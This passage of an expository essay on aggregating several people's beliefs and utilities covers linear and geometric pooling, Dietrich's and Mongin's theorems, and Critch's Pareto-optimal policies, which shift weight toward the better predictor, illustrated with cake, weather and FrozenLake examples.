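| Linear pooling | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
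| Geometric pooling | 0.5 | −2 | 0.51, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

Before the news, both methods count against the duel, although both men want to fight. After it, an aggregator that averages the men's new beliefs gives state 1 a probability of 0.72 and values the duel at −0.19. But under Bayes' rule, an aggregator that started with probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 should divide the first two by 0.60, giving 0.83 and 0.17. The duel is then worth 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.17 × 2, or about 0.08, so the aggregator should now favour it.

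The verdict therefore depends on whether the aggregator averages the men's beliefs before or after taking in the news. Dietrich notes that someone could exploit this by delaying information. A second who wanted to prevent the duel would try to have the men's beliefs averaged again after the news.

An aggregator that averages afresh after each piece of news can also lose money whatever happens. Before the news, it considers 83p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the first man is stronger and refunds the price if there is a superior weapon. If it buys the bet and then learns that there is no such weapon, it will sell the bet back for 72p and lose 11p. A bookmaker can also sell it, before the news, a second bet that costs 6p and pays 10p if there is no superior weapon. The aggregator considers this price fair too, because it puts the chance of there being no superior weapon at 60%. Across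 both bets, it loses about 7p if there is no superior weapon and 6p if there is.

### Geometric pooling

The last row of the table doesn't have this problem. *Geometric pooling* multiplies the principals' probabilities for each state after raising them to powers that serve as weights:

p₀(s) = c · p₁(s)^w₁ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ, with w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

The constant c makes the results sum to one. With equal weights for two people, the rule takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state, then rescales. In the duel, the square roots for the three states are about 0.357, 0.087 and 0.265, which rescale to the figures in the table. After the news, the first two rescale to 0.80 and 0.20, the same result as merging the men's new beliefs.

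Geometric pooling always gives the same result whether people update by Bayes' rule before or after their beliefs are pooled. When a person learns that event E occurred, they divide their probability for each remaining state by their old probability of E. Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities together, so these divisors combine into one constant, which the final rescaling removes. If the probabilities were added instead, each divisor would affect only one person's term and so change the balance between people.

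Dietrich proved that no other method will do, given three requirements on how the aggregator forms its preferences from those of the principals.

- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns the same event, the aggregator's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- *Minimal Pareto*: if the principals have the same belief about every event and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the aggregator.
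- *Continuity*: small changes in the principals' preferences do not make the aggregator's preferences jump.

Suppose there are at least three states, each principal's utilities are fixed, and there is always at least one state that no principal rules out. An aggregator that maximises expected utility then satisfies the three requirements if and only if it combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. If the principals' utilities can change too, the weights may depend on those utilities but not on the principals' beliefs. Much as in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights on utilities may be zero or negative unless one strengthens minimal Pareto.

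The reason lies in the ratios between probabilities. If everyone learns that only two states remain, each person's new belief depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they had given those states. By dynamic rationality, the aggregator's ratio for the two states can then depend only on the principals' ratios. Dietrich shows that the same function, f, relates them for every pair of states. With a third state, ratios also have to multiply: if state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, and state 2 is three times as likely as state 3, then state 1 is six times as likely as state 3. So f(xy) = f(x)f(y), where x and y are lists of the principals' ratios and xy multiplies them person by person. The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are products of powers. The powers sum to one because minimal Pareto requires the aggregator to adopt any belief that all the principals share. With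 only two states, ratios don't have to multiply in this way, and linear pooling also satisfies the requirements.

Geometric pooling can also solve the urn problem. If one principal learns something in private, a geometric pool changes as if everyone had learned it, as long as that principal has some weight. Ada and Ben start with the same belief about the four possible pairs of balls. Each then draws a white ball and rules out two pairs. Only the pair of white balls is still possible for both, so the pool gives it a probability of 100%.

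### What linear pooling does better

This success depends on how the aggregator describes the states. If the only states are "even" and "odd", Ada and Ben both give them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and so does the geometric pool. Minimal Pareto requires this, because their beliefs about those two states are identical. It protects against spurious agreement only if the states include whatever people's beliefs rest on, such as the colour of each ball.

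Geometric pooling can also give a worse answer when the possible states are described in more detail. Suppose Ada and Ben both give dry weather a 50% chance. Ada gives drizzle a 40% chance and a storm 10%, and Ben reverses these two figures. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives the three states 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which puts dry weather at 56% after rescaling. If the friend did not distinguish drizzle from storms, she would get 50%. A disagreement about the kind of rain seems no reason for her to be more confident than either of them that it will be dry. Linear pooling gives 50% in both cases, because it calculates an event's probability only from people's probabilities for that event.

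Dietrich acknowledges this advantage but doubts that it amounts to much in practice. When people consider possibilities they had overlooked, they often revise their other probabilities too. Linear pooling would then also give a different answer, because its inputs would have changed. Dietrich adds that an ideal rational agent would have a single, maximally detailed set of states, so the problem matters more for people who build aggregators than for the theory of rational groups.

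Geometric pooling also gives each principal a veto. If Ada gives a state a probability of zero and has any weight, the friend must rule it out too, however likely Ben thinks it is. This helps in the urn example, because Ada has seen her ball, but it is harmful if she is merely overconfident. Dietrich assumes that there is at least one state that everyone considers possible, so the vetoes never rule out every state, but they can still rule out the true one.

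### Leaving the belief to a separate inquiry

Pivato and Tchouante think that both theorems cover too much. They see no reason why one theorem should determine both what the aggregator should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should trade one person's gains against another's, which is an ethical question. The best way to merge beliefs also varies with the situation. Someone who knows about the urn should work out what Ada and Ben have seen, but neither set of axioms takes that evidence into account.

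The alternative is to apply the Pareto principle only to bets that reveal people's utilities without involving their disagreements about facts. Pivato and Tchouante recount that Mongin and Pivato did this in 2020 by separating an objective source of uncertainty, such as a lottery machine, from a subjective one. If the aggregator respects unanimity only about bets on the objective source, its utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and everyone must agree about the objective source. The aggregator can hold any belief about the subjective source. In 2022 Pivato obtained a similar result without assuming an objective source. In that model, people receive an endless stream of information, and the aggregator must respect only unanimous preferences that persist in the long run.

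Pivato and Tchouante replace the lottery machine with the fine detail of ordinary events. Ada and Ben may disagree about how warm Saturday will be, but both would give the sixth decimal place of the temperature about a 10% chance of being a 7. For a wide class of beliefs, people's probabilities for a digit converge as one moves to later decimal places. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people who know little about the mechanics of a roulette wheel can agree on its odds. If the aggregator respects the unanimous preferences that emerge in the limit, its utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, but its belief is again unconstrained. Complementary ignorance is much less of a problem here, because private information about the weather does not change anyone's odds for the digits in the limit.

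Pivato and Tchouante offer a second principle for beliefs, which applies only to acts with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. It places no restriction on utilities. If people have precise beliefs, it makes the aggregator's belief a weighted average of theirs. This is linear pooling again, and it gives the wrong answer about the urn. But an aggregator can now reject this principle without giving up the sum of utilities.

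### Pooling once and then updating

The trouble with linear pooling in the duel came from averaging again after the news. An aggregator can instead average once, treat the result as its own belief, and from then on follow Bayes' rule like anyone else. Suppose it starts with p₀ = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ and learns E. Its new probability for a state s within E is

p₀(s | E) = [w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s)] / [w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E)].

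Here p(s | E) means the probability of s after learning E. Since pᵢ(s) equals pᵢ(E) × pᵢ(s | E), the new belief is again a weighted average, this time of the principals' updated beliefs. The weight of person i is now

wᵢpᵢ(E) / [w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E)].

The aggregator multiplies each person's old weight by the probability that person had assigned to what actually happened, then rescales the weights. The first duellist had put the chance of no superior weapon at 90% and the second at 30%, so their equal weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging their new beliefs with those weights gives state 1 a probability of 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires.

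An aggregator can't get this result by applying a fixed formula to people's current beliefs. Suppose the second duellist had started with 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The news would still have left him at 50% for each of the first two states, but he would have considered the news as likely as the first man did, so the weights would have stayed equal. The two histories lead to the same current beliefs but require different weights. Dietrich confirms that linear pooling still fails if the weights can vary with people's current preferences, unless one person supplies the whole belief. The aggregator has to use people's earlier beliefs, and its forecast will depend on when it first averaged them.

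This matters most when the principals do not change their minds. Suppose Ada is convinced that every Saturday has a 30% chance of rain, whatever happened on the others, and Ben is equally convinced of 60%. The friend starts with equal weights and a forecast of 45%. If the first Saturday is wet, Ben's weight rises to two thirds, because he gave rain twice the probability that Ada did. The friend then puts the chance of rain on the next Saturday at 50%. If she instead averaged their beliefs again with equal weights, she would stay at 45%.

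Suppose instead that the first four Saturdays are dry. Each one multiplies Ada's weight relative to Ben's by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, so after four her weight is about 90%. The friend's forecast chance of rain falls to about 33%, and the beach, which the friend had ranked below the museum, now scores 12.08 to the museum's 12. Ada gets her favourite outing because her forecasts were better, though her enjoyment counts for no more than it did at the start. If the friend had maximised a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own belief, the same dry Saturdays would have increased the weight on Ada's utilities as well.

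## Policies that shift weight toward the better predictor

In January 2017, Andrew Critch proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an agent that acts repeatedly and respects the ex ante Pareto principle must shift weight toward the utility of whichever principal better predicted what it observed. That October, Critch and Russell restated the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* and connected it with contracts and shared software. In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell shortened the proof in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and ran such an agent in a small grid world.

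The practical concern behind these papers is that two countries unable to agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do may each build their own and rush to finish first, leaving less time to make it safe. Similarly, a couple who can't agree about a household robot may get one each. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) suggests that formal methods could help by producing policies that every party prefers both to simple compromises and to racing.

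### One agent, several models of the world

The principals choose a policy before the agent starts work. The agent then goes through a fixed number of steps. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and it remembers everything it has observed and done. The policy may specify a single action or assign probabilities to several.

Each principal has a model of the agent's environment that specifies the possible hidden states, how likely the environment is to start in each, how the agent's actions change the state, and how likely each state is to produce each observation. The model and the principal's utility function together form a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The utility depends on the whole sequence of states and need not be a sum of rewards for separate steps.

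The principals must agree on what the agent can do, what it might observe and how many steps there are. They can disagree about everything else, including which hidden states exist. Two owners of a medical robot could disagree about whether infections or allergies cause a patient's symptoms, as long as they agree on which symptoms the robot can detect and which treatments it can give.

Each principal can use their own model to calculate the expected utility of any policy π, written E₁(π) for principal 1 and E₂(π) for principal 2. A policy is Pareto optimal *ex ante* if no other policy would raise one of these numbers without lowering the other. The papers concentrate on two principals, but the results extend to any number.

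Critch also assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge, so that each knows what the others believe, knows that they know it, and so on. Critch calls this critical, because people usually learn something when they find out that others disagree. The theorem applies to disagreement that remains once nobody wants to revise their beliefs further. It covers Ada and Ben if Ben still puts the chance of rain at 60% after hearing that Ada puts it at 30%. But if Ada suspects that Ben has seen a weather report, she may want to know what it said, and might accept a lower weight in return for the information. Critch leaves the design of such trades as an open problem.

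### Betting on the colour of a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will either divide it equally or give all of it to one of them. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it decides.

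If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

The bet appeals to them only because they disagree. If both gave red a 50% chance, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and they would rather have half a cake for certain. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, so each has to be more than two thirds sure of winning to accept the bet. The bet also lowers their total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour, so it resembles the agreements that Mongin called spurious.

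### Why fixed weights cannot produce the bet

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if r is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if r is below one third, and halves it if r is in between.

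The cake's color could matter only if two options tie. When r is exactly one third, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score equally, so the robot could halve a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect 18. She can never expect more than 20 at this value of r, nor can Bob when r is two thirds. So whatever r is, at least one of them expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

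The bet maximises a sum with fixed weights if the robot evaluates whole policies before it sees the cake. With equal weights, the two expected utilities add up to 54 for the bet and 40 for halving. In these sums, Alice's utility from whatever the robot does with a red cake is multiplied by 0.9, and Bob's by 0.1. A robot that waits to see the colour and then counts them equally leaves out these factors, so it would approve the bet in advance and then fail to carry it out.

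If the robot keeps the factors, giving a red cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, and halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. If the cake is green, the scores for giving it to Alice and to Bob are swapped. The robot therefore gives a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob, as agreed.

### The proof

Critch's theorem extends this calculation to any number of steps.

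1. *Pareto-optimal policies maximise a weighted sum.* Before it starts, the agent can toss a coin to choose between two policies and then follow the chosen one throughout. Everyone agrees about the coin, so each principal's expected utility from the mixture is the average of their expected utilities from the two policies. If one plots E₁ against E₂ for every available policy, the points therefore fill a polygon with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper right boundary, where a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, which add up to one. The policy maximises

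   w₁E₁(π) + w₂E₂(π).

2. *This is the same as solving one problem with a hidden coin.* Imagine an environment that begins with the toss of a weighted coin, which the agent never sees. With probability w₁, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. With probability w₂, the same is true of principal 2. The expected utility of a policy in this environment is exactly the weighted sum in step 1. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the ones that would be best for a single decision-maker in the imaginary environment.

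3. *A single decision-maker can plan one history at a time.* After any history that might occur, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility given that history, assuming that the agent also chooses well later. What it would have done after some other history makes no difference. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the principle of optimality.

4. *Bayes' rule gives the probability of each side of the coin.* Let L₁(h) be the likelihood that principal 1's model gives to the observations in history h, given the actions that the agent took, and define L₂(h) in the same way. After h, the probability that the coin landed on principal 1's side is

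   w₁L₁(h) / [w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h)].

   The agent's own actions give no further evidence about the coin, because the policy chooses them from the history alone.

5. *The probabilities become weights.* Write E₁(U₁ | h, a) for the utility that principal 1 expects if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows the rest of the policy. In the imaginary environment, the expected utility of a is the average of the two principals' figures, weighted by the probabilities in step 4. Those probabilities have the same divisor for every action, so it can be dropped. After h, the agent must therefore choose the action that maximises

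   w₁L₁(h)·E₁(U₁ | h, a) + w₂L₂(h)·E₂(U₂ | h, a).

A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it satisfies this condition after every history. The condition is recursive because an action's value depends on what the agent does later, so one solves it backwards from the last step. After a history that both principals considered impossible, both terms are zero and the agent may do anything.

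The formula calculates each principal's expected utility from their own beliefs, updated on what the agent has observed. It also multiplies each principal's starting weight by their likelihood, which is the probability they had assigned to those observations. Only the ratio of these likelihoods affects the agent's choices, so a principal who predicts badly loses no influence if the other predicts equally badly.

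The agent receives the principals' models in advance and works out its policy from them. It does not learn by trial and error, which is what "reinforcement learning" usually means. A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues, published at NIPS 2018, objected to the name for this reason.

### One dry Saturday

The rule differs from averaging Ada's and Ben's beliefs once and then following Bayes' rule, although the weights change by the same amount. Suppose again that Ada and Ben stick to their forecasts of 30% and 60% for every Saturday. Their friend starts by weighting them equally and will choose between the beach and the museum on two Saturdays.

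On the first Saturday, the beach has an expected value of 7 for Ada and 3.2 for Ben, and the museum has 2 for Ada and 10 for Ben, so the museum wins by an average of 6 to 5.1. If the day is dry, which Ada gave a probability of 0.7 and Ben 0.4, Ada's weight rises to 0.7/1.1, or 64%, and the beach now wins by 5.6 to 4.9. If the day is wet, Ada's weight falls to a third and they go to the museum again.

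By contrast, a friend who used the new weights only to average the forecasts would put the chance of rain at 41% after a dry Saturday. With equal weights on Ada's and Ben's utilities, the beach would score 10.6 and the museum 12, so they would still go to the museum. Under Critch's rule, the friend also gives more weight to Ada's love of the beach.

The new plan makes the second Saturday worth 5.5 to Ada and 7.28 to Ben, before either knows the weather on the first. If they had instead used a lottery with a 40% chance of the beach, Ben would still expect 7.28, because he thinks the first Saturday has a 40% chance of being dry, but Ada would expect only 4. Basing the choice on the weather helps Ada without making Ben worse off by his own forecast, because they go to the beach in circumstances that she considers more likely than he does.

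Critch describes a Pareto-optimal policy as settling a bet at each step, until there is no further bet it could settle that both principals would want to make. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they start with equal weights, Alice's weight rises to 82% if the Horsemen appear and falls to 11% if they don't. Critch and Russell expect contracts between people with different beliefs to contain similar bets, even if nobody calls them bets. They suggest that making the bets explicit could produce contracts that both sides like better, provided the losers still keep to them.

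The shift in weight can outlast the disagreement that caused it. Once Alice and Bob have seen that the cake is red, they agree about its colour, but Alice still gets all of it. The rule therefore differs from a method for correcting mistaken beliefs, which would have no further effect once they agreed.

Critch also considers taking the hidden coin more literally. In the imaginary environment, evidence that the world works as Alice believes is also evidence that her utility function is the right one to pursue. Critch admits that this connection between facts and values is a fiction, and that many people would call it a category mistake. But someone who was in effect acting for several outlooks at once might experience a shift in weight as discovering the answer to a moral question. This reading is hard to accept in the cake example, since the colour is no evidence that Alice deserves more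 cake.

### Harsanyi's theorem as a special case

If the principals share a belief, they assign the same likelihood to what the agent observes, so the likelihoods factor out of the formula and the weights stay at their initial values. Both principals also use the same probabilities to calculate expectations, so after every history the agent maximises the expected value of Harsanyi's weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

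The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things that don't affect the agent's observations. Suppose Ada and Ben disagree only about whether sunbathing will harm their health in thirty years, and their friend will never find out. Neither will predict the friend's observations better than the other, so neither gains weight. This doesn't quite restore Harsanyi's formula, because the friend must still use Ada's belief to calculate Ada's expected utility and Ben's belief to calculate Ben's.

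### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem leaves the starting weights open, as Harsanyi's does. In the cake example they matter less than one might expect.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Halve | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
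| 82% to 95% | All to Alice | Halve | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Alice and Bob could disagree a good deal about who deserves more weight and still choose the same bet. But this also makes it harder to aim for a particular result. Suppose Alice has another offer worth 28 to her, so she won't accept the bet. An even lottery between the third and fourth policies would give her 28 and Bob 22.5. That lottery is optimal when her weight is exactly 9/11, or about 82%, but so are both policies and every other lottery between them, so the weights don't determine which one the robot should choose. Critch suggests changing the principals' utilities slightly so that the boundary of the polygon becomes curved and each pair of weights picks out a single point, but leaves the details for later work.

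A starting weight of zero creates a different problem. Critch, and Desai and colleagues, call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better for both principals, which corresponds to weak Pareto. A robot that cares only about Alice passes this test, because nothing could be better for her. Suppose the cake comes with a biscuit that only Bob would enjoy. If his weight is zero, the robot may throw the biscuit away. Strong Pareto rules this out, because giving Bob the biscuit would be better for him and no worse for Alice.

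Critch and Russell adopt the stronger definition but still allow zero weights, so their theorem needs a small correction. If both weights are positive, any change that helps one principal without hurting the other raises the weighted sum, so a policy that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal in the strong sense. Conversely, when the agent has finitely many actions, observations and steps, every policy that is optimal in the strong sense maximises a sum with positive weights. A principal who starts with a weight of zero keeps it, however good their predictions are, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

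One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality. In the reviewer's experience, people often prefer a fair agreement to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side. Positive weights do not resolve this concern, because the table includes policies that are strongly Pareto optimal but very lopsided.

The cake example also shows that a principal can gain by misreporting her beliefs. Another reviewer had liked the rule because it seemed to reward honesty, since a principal gains weight when her model explains the observations well. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob reports his belief honestly, and Alice says that she gives red a 50% chance. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.5/1.4, or 36%, which is just above a third, so the robot halves the cake. By her real belief,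 Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. An honest report would have given her more weight than she needed to get all of a red cake, so she could give some of it up in exchange for more weight if the cake is green.

The assumption of common knowledge rules out this trick, because Bob would know what Alice really believes. In practice, someone has to find out what she believes. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, along with how a machine could learn people's beliefs and utilities when they can't state them precisely.

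### How this is compatible with Mongin's theorem

The robot gives weight to both Alice and Bob and still satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle. Mongin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the robot's utility for an outcome depends on the state.

To see this, treat a policy as a single act f that yields an outcome in each state. The agent ranks acts by the sum

Σ [w₁p₁(s)u₁(f(s)) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(f(s))],

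taken over all states s. Now choose any probability function q that gives every state a positive probability, and define

v(s, x) = [w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x)] / q(s).

The agent's sum then equals Σ q(s)·v(s, f(s)). This is an expected utility with belief q and utility v, but v depends on the state s as well as the outcome x.

The proof of Mongin's theorem fails at its second step if the aggregator's utility for an outcome can vary with the state. That step uses an act that yields the same outcome in every state, and assumes the outcome has a single utility for the aggregator. Without that single utility, the later steps no longer produce a contradiction.

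Mongin pointed out this escape in his paper on experts, nineteen years before Critch's paper. He also proved a converse, that an aggregator that may have a state-dependent utility and satisfies the Pareto principle must rank acts by a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. He worked in the setting with lotteries, and Chambers and Hayashi obtained a similar representation in Savage's setting. Critch then worked out what such a sum requires of an agent that acts on what it observes.

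### What the agent believes

Mongin did not consider this solution satisfactory. The choice of q was arbitrary, so the aggregator's preferences no longer reveal what it believes. The next table shows two descriptions of the robot, with equal starting weights. The robot gives red a 50% chance in the first and a 90% chance in the second.

| Outcome | Utility if red (q = 50%) | Utility if green (q = 50%) | Utility if red (q = 90%) | Utility if green (q = 10%) |
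|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 11.1 | 100 |
| All to Bob | 3 | 27 | 1.7 | 135 |

Both descriptions assign an expected utility of 27 to the bet and 20 to halving, and their expected utilities match for every other policy too, so nothing the robot does could show which description is right. In Mongin's words, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". Mongin and Pivato also argue that once the probabilities are no longer unique, we aren't entitled to call them the aggregator's beliefs.

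The most natural choice of q is the probability of each state in the environment with the hidden coin, w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s), which is a linear pool of the principals' beliefs. For the cake, this gives red a 50% chance, as in the first description. The utility v(s, x) is then the sum of the principals' utilities for x, each multiplied by the weight that principal would have after the agent observed s.

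Mongin also considered whether asking people more questions could recover a unique belief. Much as in the method Baccelli favours for Mr Smith, people also say how they would rank acts if they held some stipulated belief. Mongin required the aggregator to answer the same questions and respect unanimous answers to them as well as unanimous preferences.

Much of the impossibility then returns. With two principals and strong Pareto, for every state, either both principals and the aggregator give it the same probability, or all three have the same utility function in that state, apart from its zero and unit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) had already found that an aggregate of two people's preferences exists only under very restrictive conditions, even with state-dependent utilities. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*,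 summarise Mongin's finding as showing that state-dependence does not help once people's beliefs are uniquely determined.

The robot fails Mongin's test. Suppose everyone has to answer as if red and green were equally likely. Alice and Bob would both rather halve the cake, since the bet would be worth only 15 to each. But the robot would still prefer the bet, by 27 to 20 using the utilities in the first description and by 75 to 56 using those in the second. The original disagreement is built into the utilities, so changing the probabilities doesn't remove it.

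How much this matters depends on what the aggregator is for. Mongin's insurer has opinions of his own, but Alice and Bob need only a policy for their robot. If they had agreed that the colours were equally likely, they would have told the robot to halve the cake instead. The robot's lack of a definite belief becomes a practical problem if they also want it to tell them how likely the cake is to be red, because the preferences that determine its policy are compatible with any answer strictly between 0 and 100%.

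## How fast the weights move

The theorem on Pareto-optimal policies shows which way each observation moves the weights. How fast they move depends on how far each principal's belief is from the truth.

### From likelihoods to rates

Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two principals give to an observation o. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by p₁(o)/p₂(o), so it adds log[p₁(o)/p₂(o)] to the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the observations are independent draws with true probabilities q(o). The average amount added is then

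Σ q(o)·log[p₁(o)/p₂(o)] = D(q‖p₂) − D(q‖p₁),

where D(q‖p) = Σ q(o)·log[q(o)/p(o)].

D(q‖p) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the belief p from the truth q. It is zero if p is correct and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives zero probability to something that can happen. By the law of large numbers, the average change over a long run stays close to the difference between the two principals' divergences, so the principal with the smaller divergence gains weight.

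Suppose Alice and Bob's robot receives a cake every day, and 60% of cakes are red. Alice puts the chance of red at 60% and Bob at 50%. Each red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each green cake multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Alice's divergence is zero. Bob's, using natural logarithms, is

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.0201.

If they start with equal weights, the typical ratio after 100 cakes is e^2.01, or about 7.5 to 1 in Alice's favour. After 500 cakes it is over 23,000 to 1.

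Luck matters a lot at first. If 55 of the first 100 cakes are red instead of 60, the weights are almost equal, and if 65 are red, Alice's weight is 57 times Bob's. Bob has about an 18% chance of having the larger weight after 100 cakes, but only about 1% after 500.

Larger disagreements resolve much faster. If Ada is right that it rains on 30% of Saturdays and Ben says 60%, a typical run of 25 Saturdays gives Ada a lead of 99 to 1. For small disagreements, the rate is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. If Bob had said 59% instead of 50%, Alice would have needed almost 10,000 cakes to reach 7.5 to 1.

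These rates count observations, not days. A robot that makes thousands of independent observations an hour could settle Alice and Bob's disagreement before lunch.

The rule can give nearly all the weight to a principal whose forecasts are poor, as long as the other principal's are worse. If it rains on 45% of Saturdays, Ada and Ben are both wrong by 15 percentage points, but Ben's divergence is slightly smaller, so he gains weight in the long run.

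### Why both principals expect to gain

Bob thinks that half the cakes will be red. By his forecast, Alice's belief has a positive divergence of about 0.0204, so he expects his weight to lead hers by 7.7 to 1 after 100 cakes. When any two principals disagree about the observations, each calculates a divergence of zero for their own belief and a positive one for the other's, so each expects to gain weight relative to the other.

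A single cake shows the effect. From equal weights, Alice's weight rises to 54.5% if the cake is red and falls to 44.4% if it is green. By her forecast, her average weight afterwards is 0.6 × 54.5% + 0.4 × 44.4%, or 50.5%. Bob expects the same average for himself. The two expectations add up to 101%, which is possible only because Alice and Bob use different probabilities.

### The FrozenLake experiment

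Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard simulation in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. They gave the grid two kinds of goal, one for each principal. Principal 1 believed that every move succeeds, while Principal 2 believed that 20% of moves fail and leave the agent on an unintended neighbouring square. The agent could always see where it was.

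In the first run, moves never failed. The agent initially headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move multiplied principal 1's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, that weight had grown by a factor of about six, and at frame 9 the agent turned towards principal 1's goal.

The second run used the same policy in a world where moves could fail, and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered failure impossible, so principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero, and the agent went to principal 2's goal.

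The two runs differ so much in speed because a divergence depends on which belief is true. If moves never fail, principal 2's divergence is only 0.22 per move, but if moves can fail, principal 1's is infinite. Even if only 1% of moves failed, principal 1 would eventually lose all its weight, despite being much closer to the true rate than principal 2.

Principal 1 could have avoided this by allowing a 1% chance of failure. A failed move would then have divided that principal's relative weight by 20, and about fourteen successes would have made up for it. Each success would have raised the weight only slightly less, multiplying it by 1.24 instead of 1.25.

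Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal's expectations changed, since a principal who expects little from the agent may want to end the arrangement. From each point on the two routes, they simulated 100 continuations in a world that worked as the loser believed. In the first run, principal 2 expected a high chance of success until frame 9, but that estimate fell sharply once the agent turned. The earlier optimism was consistent with principal 2's belief that each further move had a 20% chance of failing, which would give principal 2 all the weight. In the second run, principal 1's expectations dropped steeply as soon as the first move failed.

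One toy environment is weak evidence about how such an agent would work in practice. The theorem already implies that the weights will shift, so the runs mainly illustrate it and check the software. In each run, one principal's model was exactly right, which real principals can't count on. NIPS reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues pointed out that the grid had very few states and that the agent could fully observe its state, although the theorem covers hidden states. They wanted tests in more varied environments.

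### Sharing instead of winning outright

On the grid, the agent had to head for one goal or the other. If it can divide something between the principals, the outcome can change gradually as the weights do. Economists studied this kind of division long before Critch's theorem. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson considered groups that choose a risky venture together and share the proceeds, though their members may have different beliefs and attitudes to risk.

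Let xᵢ(s) be the amount that member i receives in state s, and let uᵢ′ be member i's marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money. If both members receive something in every state, a Pareto-optimal division satisfies

w₁p₁(s)·u₁′(x₁(s)) = w₂p₂(s)·u₂′(x₂(s)).

If the left side were larger, moving a penny from member 2 to member 1 in state s would raise the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Each member therefore gets more in the states they consider relatively likely. A member's marginal utility falls as they receive more, so the transfers stop before one member has everything.

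Wilson asked when such a group acts as if it were one person with a single belief and utility function. He connected this with linear sharing rules, under which each member receives in a given state a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that his main result needed correcting. When beliefs differ, linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary for a group to act this way.

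If each member's utility is the logarithm of their money and the weights sum to one, the group ranks ventures by the linear pool w₁p₁ + w₂p₂. If their utilities have the form −e^(−x/r), where a larger r means more tolerance for risk, the group uses a geometric pool, and members with a larger r have more influence on the group's belief. Mongin's impossibility theorem does not rule out these group beliefs, because the group ranks only total amounts, assuming it will divide each total optimally, rather than ranking every possible division.

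*Bilateral Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Exposure Constraints* notes that Wilson's approach requires members to agree about which events have zero probability. The principals in FrozenLake disagree about this, so a single failed move could end one principal's influence.

A planner can repeat the same division over time. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture with code, models a planner who divides a fixed amount between two people with logarithmic utility in every period. Each person's share equals their current weight.

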